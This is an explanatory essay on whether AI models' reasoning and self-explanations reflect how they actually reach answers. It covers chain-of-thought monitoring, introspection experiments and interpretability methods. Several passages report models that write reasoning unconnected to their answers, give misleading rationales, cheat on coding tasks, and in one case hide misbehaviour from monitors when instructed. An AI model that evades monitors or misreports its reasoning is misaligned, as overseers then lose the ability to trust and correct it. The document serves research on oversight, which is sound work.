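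Even written reasoning that a model needs can mislead readers about why the model chose one option over another. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, a 2026 study, inserts fragments into a model's reasoning, such as a remark that it should avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The inserted fragments shape what the model writes, and researchers know where they came from only because they put them there.

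### Reasoning that goes unwritten

How much a chain of thought can reveal therefore depends on what a model can do without one, and that changed a lot in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose results OpenAI includes in the system card, tested models on competition mathematics problems without letting them write any reasoning. It measured how long humans take to solve the problems that a model gets right half the time. The figure was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and 30.9 minutes for Astra. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure.

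Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, gives this as one reason the team now works more on monitoring models' activations directly.

We could once safely assume that a model had to write out its reasoning to solve a problem that takes a person half an hour. Astra can now apparently solve many such problems without doing so, and when it does write out reasoning for one, the text may have played no part in producing the answer. Hard enough tasks still require written reasoning, but fewer tasks are now that hard.

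Astra also writes less reasoning than Sol. OpenAI compared how well monitors could answer questions about what each model had done, using only its reasoning. Some questions were close to Chen and colleagues' test: the testers changed something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and the monitor had to judge whether the change had influenced the answer. Others asked which steps the model had taken on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether it had cheated on a programming task. Monitors did worse with Astra's reasoning than with Sol's at most lengths of text, mainly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and often left out the evidence they needed. Sometimes there was hardly any reasoning. When OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length, most of the gap disappeared.

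It persisted in one set of health questions, where a change to the prompt, apparently the addition of the patient's own opinion, shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Turpin and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023, though Astra is far more capable than the models they tested. Oddly, Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the added material more often than Sol's did. Astra's answers were also a better guide to the patient's influence than its reasoning was.

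In another of OpenAI's examples, the written reasoning plainly played no part in reaching the answer. The testers asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else in its reasoning. Astra described a quiet room with sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then answered correctly. Sol and an older model had both disobeyed the instruction and written down a name, William Clark, who was Ronald Reagan's interior secretary. If Astra can write about a desk while it recalls a name, it could presumably also write a tidy argument unrelated to how it found the answer.

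OpenAI measured this kind of control more widely by adding instructions to thousands of benchmark questions, such as to reason only in lowercase or avoid certain words. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. In other tests, Astra could sometimes hide misbehaviour from monitors when told to. OpenAI does not know why control has increased so much. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or punish the content of the reasoning during training, and it has found that control rises with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

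The reasoning that Astra does write is harder to read than its predecessors'. The AI Security Institute found that people can generally follow it, but that it is more compressed and contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear. Outsiders often see only a summary of this text, and in the institute's tests on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing.

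## Can a model say afterwards why it did something?

When a model's written reasoning is missing or hard to follow, a user can still ask the model why it answered as it did. The reply is a self-explanation, and models nearly always provide one.

Suppose a language model has recommended refusing a loan and the bank's officer asks it why. The program adds the question to the conversation and runs the model on the whole text, generating an answer one token at a time, as it would for any other question. No step looks up a record of how the model reached its recommendation. If the model answers that the applicant's debts were too high, it may do so because the debts affected its recommendation, or because people who refuse loans usually give reasons like that.

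The model has partial access to its earlier computation when it generates the new tokens. At each layer, attention can draw on what the network had computed by that depth for every earlier token, including the tokens of the recommendation. Information computed only in the last layers is therefore available only to the last layers of the new run, which leaves few layers to process it. The model may also not use the information available to it.

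### Sarkar's argument

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the reasons a model gives for its output are not explanations. Sarkar requires an explanation to draw on facts about what produced the output, such as the training data, the model's settings or its activations. Asking for reasons only starts another run of the model, which predicts text that will satisfy the request. If that run has no access to facts about the first one, it cannot report them, however sensible the reply sounds. Asking for the answer and the reasons in a single message makes no difference, because the reasons are still predicted text. Sarkar calls such replies "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe.

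Sarkar illustrates the harm with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT said it was and named two legal databases that supposedly contained it.

Sarkar suggests that assistants should respond to such requests by warning that they cannot explain their own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against what they said. This is sensible because the officer can assess an argument for refusing the loan without knowing where it came from.

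The claim that a model cannot explain itself is weaker. Sarkar is right that a model produces its reasons in the same way as any other text, but the earlier computation could still inform those reasons. That depends on whether the model uses the activations its attention can reach, which researchers can test.

### Did you mean to say that?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in October 2025) tested this with Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind, then wrote in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident.

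Lindsey then repeated the test, this time adding a direction that stands for "bread" to the model's activations for the sentence, before the reply. The model often accepted the word as its own. Adding the direction only after the reply did not have this effect, and adding the direction for another word had less effect. The text of the conversation was the same each time, so the model's claim about what it had meant must have depended on its earlier activations.

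*Latent Introspection* (2026) gives similar evidence from an open model, Qwen-32B. The researchers inserted a concept into the model during the first part of a conversation and stopped before asking about it, so the text contained no clues to it. When the model had to pick the concept from a list of nine, its answers carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the right one, compared with about 3.2 bits if it had always answered correctly.

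So a self-report can draw on the earlier computation. But Lindsey's experiment also gives good reason to distrust such reports. When Opus 4.1 accepted the planted word, it made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind. A user would have no way to tell which part of the reply depended on the model's activations and which part was made up.

### Noticing something without knowing what

In another experiment, Lindsey told the models that a researcher might insert "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. To make a direction for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activation after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for other words. During the test, Lindsey added this direction at various strengths to the activations at one layer, much as Cox and colleagues pushed their models towards yes or no.

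Lindsey wanted to rule out replies that only look like introspection. A report had to be accurate and depend on the state it described, but not through text the model had already written, since anyone can read that. The model also had to register the state in some form before putting it into words, though Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this. A trial therefore counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it wrote the inserted word.

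At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. In one of the odder failures, with "ocean" inserted, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Even in the successes, Lindsey could verify only that the model had noticed the insertion and named it correctly, and its descriptions of how the thought felt may have been invented.

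In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B reported an insertion in up to 53.9 per cent of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". The wrong guesses were not related to the inserted concept, as they should have been if the model could partly identify it. The model seems to detect that something is unusual and then fill in a common, concrete word.

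Some reports of inserted thoughts may also come from a readiness to say yes to strange questions. In one setting with a concept inserted, Qwen agreed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported inserted thoughts more often than this in the same setting, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is real.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how this works in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Certain features make the model answer "no" by default. An inserted concept disturbs features in earlier layers, and those features switch off the "no" features. Naming the concept depends mostly on other parts of the network, in later layers.

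The ability appears only after training in which the model learns to prefer one answer over another. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. Removing a direction that makes the finished model refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A model's denial that it notices anything may therefore reflect how its developers trained it to talk about itself more than it reflects its activations.

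Smaller models did not show the ability in Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). Ferrara altered the computation of eight open models, the largest with 15 billion parameters, and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers distinguished real alterations from fake ones no better than guessing (AUC 0.5007). Yet in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the alteration, a probe could detect it from the activations with 75.0 and 95.8 per cent accuracy, so the activations contained information that the answers mostly did not reflect. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but expressed less confidence when Ferrara had really changed something.

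Ferrara's conclusion that current open models cannot introspect is too broad, because Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B are open models too. They are larger than any model Ferrara tested, but the kinds of alteration also differed, so size may not fully explain the different results. A model that can detect tampering with its activations may still be unable to identify why it recommended refusing a loan.

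### People also misreport their reasons

*Telling more than we can know*, a well-known 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes how poorly people report the causes of their own behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald see a close resemblance to their own results. They read Nisbett and Wilson as saying that people do detect that something unusual has happened in their minds, but make up an account of what it was afterwards. Ferrara mentions later experiments in which people didn't notice that someone had swapped the outcome of their choice.

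People are sometimes right about their reasons, however. The best result that Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues found in the literature (*Self-Interpretability*, 2025) was a correlation of about 0.80 between how much weight people said they gave to different features of an option and how much those features actually affected their choices. So the human evidence does not support the view that something that often confabulates can never explain itself.

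We are much better placed to catch a model's false self-explanation than a person's. A psychologist can influence a person's thinking only by changing what the person sees or hears, whereas Lindsey could set part of a model's internal state and compare the model's report with it. Researchers can also return a model to the moment before a decision and run it a hundred times with one word changed, which nobody can do with a person.

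On the other hand, before checking, we have less reason to trust a model's explanation than a person's. If a friend says she left a party because she was tired, we know from our own experience how tiredness affects people, so her explanation is at least plausible. A language model learned to give reasons largely from text by people, whose brains work differently, so its account may describe how a person would have reached the answer rather than how the model did. Lindsey notes, for example, that models can misdescribe how they carry out calculations.

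### Predicting the next answer

Planted words are very different from medical advice or loan decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model's self-explanations carry some information about its ordinary decisions. The paper's premise is that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases.

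Suppose a model outputs a diagnosis of heart disease for a patient, along with an explanation. A second model, the predictor, receives the patient's details, the diagnosis, and the details of another patient who differs in one or two respects. It predicts the first model's answer for the other patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then run the first model on the other patient's details and check the predictions.

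The explanation's benefit is the rise in the predictor's accuracy. Since a predictor that is already right 95 per cent of the time has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the rise by the largest rise possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, for instance, they close 6 points of a 20-point gap, a normalised gain of 30 per cent. A gain of 100 per cent means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse.

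Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, with five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from seven datasets on topics such as diabetes, income, employee turnover and moral dilemmas. For most datasets, they chose each changed case from real entries, which avoids patients with medically impossible combinations of symptoms.

Explanations improved prediction accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with normalised gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The smallest models had some of the least helpful explanations, but among the larger ones, more size or more reasoning brought little further improvement. The gain also varied greatly by subject, averaging 42.8 per cent across the models on diabetes but only 6.0 per cent on moral dilemmas.

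Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. But for one model, Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have had a gain of 77.8 per cent. The gain with Qwen's explanations was 35.6 per cent, so most of the shortfall must have another cause.

About 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the changed case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. A reader would therefore expect it to go straight on again when the researchers swapped the men and the women, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, killing the men in both cases.

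These results show that self-explanations, on average, contain information about which facts sway a model, but they show much less about how those facts sway it. If a model attributes its diagnosis to the patient's age and chest pain, the explanation is equally useful to a predictor, and earns the same score, whether the model added up risk factors or matched the patient to a typical case from its training data. The researchers had models give some explanations before the answer and others after it, so some explanations could have influenced the answers they explained. They tested only choices between two options, where a model had no obvious incentive to hide its reasons.

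### How much of the benefit is self-knowledge?

Perhaps any sensible argument for the answer would have helped the predictor just as much. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models from each family:

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's |
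|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were better than those written by other models, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 points, and explanations from other models, which had no access to the first model's computation, provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

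The self-explanations could still be true. Models that learned from similar data may well judge patients in similar ways, so one model can often guess another's reasons correctly. But most of what the predictors learned could have come from a good justification, and only the small remainder is evidence of self-knowledge.

In an online summary of the work, Mayne and colleagues suggest that even the remainder may come from facts models learned about themselves during training, rather than from looking inward. In the same way, people can know they are bad at chess without observing their own thoughts. Such knowledge would help a model describe how it usually behaves, but not notice when it reached a particular answer differently.

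### Teaching models to report what sways them

Plunkett and colleagues studied this kind of learned self-knowledge directly. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to make choices for 100 imaginary customers. In one case the model was to imagine being Macbeth and shopping for a flat. Each customer chose the option with the higher score

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where the x's are five features, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the w's are weights that the researchers drew at random. The models saw only the resulting choices, 50 for each customer, and never the weights.

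The models had to state how heavily they weighed each feature in a new conversation that showed none of their choices. Their answers correlated with the weights that best fit their actual choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The same models without this training could hardly guess the weights, so the trained models were not just relying on common sense about flats. After further training on correct reports for half of the customers, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75, close to the best human result.

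Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models were introspecting. A model that learned to choose like Macbeth may also have learned to describe Macbeth's tastes, without the description drawing on the computation behind any choice. Such a description could be accurate about how the model generally chooses and still be wrong about why it made one unusual choice.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) came closer to explaining single decisions in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Like Chen and colleagues, they gave a model, Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "Hint: B". They then trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer, and to what. The copy got both parts right 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for a Llama model trained on the same task and 8.9 per cent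 for Qwen without the training. Untrained Qwen nearly always answered that the hint made no difference.

The gap between the copy and Llama suggests that being nearly the same network helps. The copy might predict the hint's effect by examining what the hint did, or by working out what it would answer without the hint, which a different model cannot do as well. The second method works well for predicting a hint's effect, but it requires someone to ask about the hint, and the officer who wants to know why the model refused a loan may not know what to ask about.

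Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, therefore tried to get models to mention such influences without being asked about them. They took a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and inserted the word "secretly". A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the added word changes the model's answer, say from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", and leave it out if the answer stays the same. During training, the model received a reward of 1 when its explanation met this standard and 0 when it didn't.

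The researchers scored the explanations by how closely mentions of the inserted word correlated with its influence, so a model that always or never mentions the word scores zero. With inserted words, training raised the scores from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but much less to other kinds of influence. Llama trained on inserted words scored only 0.178 when the influence was a suggested answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and Qwen showed no transfer.

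Cheah and colleagues also trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, but they still tended to leave the influence out when they explained their answers. Detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills. Similarly, Ferrara's probe could find information that the models did not report.

Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions were influential before training and did not measure how much the models' decisions changed during it, so some of the improvement in the scores may come from changed decisions rather than more honest explanations. The weak transfer is a bigger obstacle to using the method, because the influences that matter most in practice are the ones nobody thought to include in the training.

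### Do the usual tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that researchers should not apply the usual faithfulness tests to self-explanations, because the tests rest on three assumptions that language models violate. Most of these tests change or remove part of the input and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

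The tests of a model's explanations assume that two models give the same answers only if they reason in the same way. But a single model can give different answers, with different explanations, when someone runs it twice on the same question. The tests also assume that a model gives similar answers to similar inputs as long as its reasoning is similar, but removing a comma can change a language model's answer. A third assumption is that each part of the input contributes separately to the answer. But a model may keep calling a review negative after researchers have removed every negative word, because it relies on what it learned in training.

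Researchers can deal with much of this by running each case many times and comparing the effect of a meaningful change with that of a trivial one, such as moving a comma. The objection about removed words partly supports the tests, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. If a model attributes its verdict to the word "dreadful" but gives the same verdict without it, the explanation may well be false. The objection is stronger against single scores from single runs. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that different faithfulness measures can disagree substantially about the same self-explanations.

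Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also judge self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. A doctor might use a model's reasons as arguments for and against a diagnosis, and check them against the patient's records. This is close to Sarkar's advice, and it works because the doctor can judge the arguments independently. But Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

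## Can the steps of a language model's computation be read from the inside?

If the steps a network actually took were readable, anyone could check the model's explanation of itself against them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover these steps from the network's activations. They already have every activation value, so they need to find units that a person can interpret and trace how those units affect one another between the prompt and the answer.

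### From activations to features

Reading a network's computation neuron by neuron is difficult because a single neuron often responds to things with no apparent connection. In the best-known example, one neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction that involves many neurons.

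A layer with only two neurons could represent three concepts by giving Texas the direction (1, 0), France (−0.5, 0.87) and music (−0.5, −0.87). A text about Texas might then produce the activation (2, 0) and a text about France (−1, 1.74). The first neuron changes with all three concepts and the second with two of them, so neither represents a single concept. As long as a text involves only one or two of the concepts, the activation still shows which ones. A text that involved all three equally would produce (0, 0), and that information would be lost. Representing concepts this way therefore works only if few of them occur together.

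A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the packing. It converts an activation h into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from the list:

rebuilt h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, and b is a fixed starting point. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

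‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers do not specify in advance which concepts the autoencoder should find. They work out afterwards what a feature stands for by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, then label it.

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not how the network produced it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that each of its features typically combines a great many neurons, so tracing one feature back through a feed-forward block leads to an unmanageably large circuit. They instead use a transcoder, which learns to predict the block's output from its input and can therefore replace the block. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has only a few features active at a time.

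### A substitute model and its graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, turned this into a method for explaining single answers. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt, with arrows for how much each contributed to later ones. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model:

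1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input at one layer and helps to predict the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. They run the original model on a prompt and save its attention patterns, which record how strongly each position draws on the others.
3. They build a substitute model for that prompt, with the transcoder in place of the feed-forward blocks and the saved attention patterns held fixed. Wherever the transcoder's prediction is off, they add the difference back in as an "error node".
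4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer.
5. They delete whatever contributes little, label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. They return to the original model, suppress or swap some of the features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The fourth step is simple because, with attention fixed, features affect one another only through multiplication and addition. A feature's contribution to a later feature is its strength times the weight of the connection between them. If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2. Suppose a "capital" feature contributes another 1.5 and an error node subtracts 0.4. The "say Austin" feature then receives 3.1, and the analyst can explain every contribution except the error node's.

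The researchers tried this with a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce Austin. The graph also shows a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and put in California features, taken from the same question about Oakland. The model answered Sacramento, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin.

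The error nodes hold whatever the transcoder failed to capture, and nobody can interpret them. They also make the substitute match the original model's output exactly on the chosen prompt, however bad the transcoder is, so a matching answer is no evidence that the graph is right. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes this error-corrected substitute from a full substitute, which runs on the transcoder's predictions alone.

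Without corrections, a model's predictions can become much worse. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually left a model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The estimate was for autoencoders, not transcoders, and researchers have improved both since, but it gives an idea of how much an error node may leave unexplained.

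The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain them. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, they found mostly the same features active in all three languages. But one crucial step depended on "antonym" features changing where attention drew information from. The method misses that step, and the researchers present it as a kind of counterexample to their own analysis.

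### Adding 36 and 59

To find out how Claude adds, Lindsey and colleagues ran it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. Some features respond to numbers of roughly a certain size, and others only to last digits.

On 36 + 59, two paths run side by side:

| Path | First | Then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | add something near 57 | add something near 36 to something near 60 | the sum is near 92 |
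| Last digit | add something ending in 9 | add something ending in 6 to something ending in 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

Claude answers 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. The last-digit path works like the table of one-digit sums that children memorise, but schools do not teach estimating the size separately.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they computed the graph again for this longer conversation, they found the same features behind the 95 as before.

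Claude's reply justifies the answer, since carrying the one does give 95. It is also a plausible account of how Claude got the answer, but nothing in the graph supports that account. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums through a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method. The reply would help a pupil understand addition, but it would mislead someone studying why the model gets some sums wrong, because they would look for a carrying step that apparently doesn't exist.

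The evidence for the last-digit path includes an experiment as well as the features' labels. The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was also active in an academic citation, where Claude had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. The researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 to a 9, which they knew in advance should change the last digit to 8, and Claude's prediction changed to 1998.

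### A rhyme chosen before the line

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because a language model writes one token at a time, Lindsey and colleagues expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the "rabbit" features were suppressed there, Claude tended to end the line with "habit" instead. Inserting a feature for "green" from another poem could produce a line that ended in "green", although that doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The same intervention at any other token had no effect on the last word.

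The planned word also influences the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features strengthen features for making comparisons, and suppressing "rabbit" changes the wording at that point. So Claude wrote "like" partly because it was planning to write "rabbit". The input attribution methods described earlier could not have revealed this, because "rabbit" is not in the prompt. Leela's chess network similarly represents a player's next move before choosing the current one.

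The researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the transcoder may have no feature for some of the words.

### How often it works, and how long it takes

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The researchers then simplified the graphs by hand for the paper's diagrams, which leave out still more. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

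These figures date from March 2025. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have since replicated and extended the method, and Neuronpedia presents their work. AI agents can now do some of the labelling.

Even so, long answers would be hard to analyze this way. A 1,000-token chain of thought involves 1,000 choices, each with its own graph. If only ten of those choices mattered and an analyst somehow knew which ten, their graphs would still take most of a working week at three hours each. At the 2025 rate, seven or eight of them would yield nothing satisfying.

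### What an intervention proves

A graph describes the substitute model, so only tests in the original model can show whether it describes the original too. Some of these tests are weaker than they look. When researchers alter a feature, they hold activations up to a chosen layer at the altered values, so the effects within those layers automatically match the graph's predictions. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and rely mostly on changes in the model's final answer.

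Those changes sometimes have to be large. To turn a request for an opposite into a request for a synonym, the researchers had to insert the synonym features at six times their normal strength. A network altered that much may do things it never does by itself. The result is still informative, since Claude gave a suitable synonym in each language rather than gibberish, but it doesn't show how much those features matter at normal strength.

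### Convincing findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A common statistical analysis of the time falsely detected brain activity in response, because it made so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance.

One way to check an interpretability method for false findings is to apply it to an untrained network, whose settings are still random. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on such networks and found that the usual overall scores often don't distinguish the resulting features from those of a trained model. This may be because text has a lot of structure, and a random network preserves much of it. A feature that responds to place names may therefore reflect only the presence of place names in the input.

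This is a serious problem for any study whose main result is a list of well-labelled features, but less so for the Dallas example. A random network has not learned that Austin is the capital of Texas, so swapping two of its features would be very unlikely to produce Sacramento. Still, a large enough intervention changes the output of any network, so these experiments need a control like the one used by Jenner and colleagues, who also tried their chess probe on a network with random settings.

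### Several circuits for one behaviour

Suppose a small network takes two statements and answers yes if exactly one is true. It could check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Or it could check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, and answer yes if either check succeeds. Both procedures give the same answers for all four possible inputs. If an analyst finds parts of the network that seem to carry out the first procedure and that reproduce every answer, the explanation will look complete, but other parts of the same network might fit the second procedure equally well.

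Cross-layer transcoders can make this worse by leaving out intermediate steps. Researchers built a small logical network whose steps they knew, and found that such a transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a few direct connections from input to output and still behave correctly. The penalty for using many features can encourage this, because skipping a step uses fewer features. Some early evidence suggests the same problem occurs in real language models, where single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour.

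Lindsey and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, which they call mechanistic unfaithfulness. An effect that passes through several features in the graph may not exist in the original model.

The usual way to choose between competing circuits is to find an intervention for which they predict different results. In the Dallas example, replacing the model's representation of Texas with that of another state should change the answer if the model first identifies the state, and should have no effect if it goes straight from Dallas to Austin. The model apparently does some of both, so there may be no single real circuit. For many purposes this hardly matters, as long as the circuits give the same prediction for the case of interest. But an analyst who has found only one circuit can't tell where the others would give different predictions.

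### Disappointing results on practical tasks

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year, the team tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalled learning little from those months because nobody knew how useful a better score was.

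The team then built a classifier on a few readable features. It generally did not handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than an ordinary probe, though the team had expected it to. Researchers got similarly poor results when they used the features to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Nanda found that simple probes and directions work better when someone already knows which concept they want to detect or change.

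Sparse autoencoders did help when nobody knew what to look for. For example, they revealed that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and they helped investigators find a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. This makes them a good source of hypotheses about a puzzling answer, and forming hypotheses is a large part of explaining one. But if the features they find were the network's own building blocks, we would expect those features to be useful for more than suggesting hypotheses.

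### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers may have given up on neurons too soon. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped gather. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share.

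InceptionV1's last layer seemed to contain almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with a newer design but the same size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for different kinds of car. Superposition would predict that the smaller versions' neurons combine unrelated things, but they did not.

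Cammarata's estimates for language models come from Qwen3-32B and treat each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons. Many neurons that seem to mix concepts developed from one concept to the next during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

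Cammarata warns against taking the 90 per cent figure too literally, because it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and it is partly subjective whether that is one job or three.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) supports part of this by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. The automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time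 or less. Facts are usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons mostly stand for related concepts.

The lesson about contributions also applies to features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary work in which a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing the feature will steer the model.

Neurons also have some practical use, and they come with the model, so they need no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a trained classifier. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour works about as well as using trained methods.

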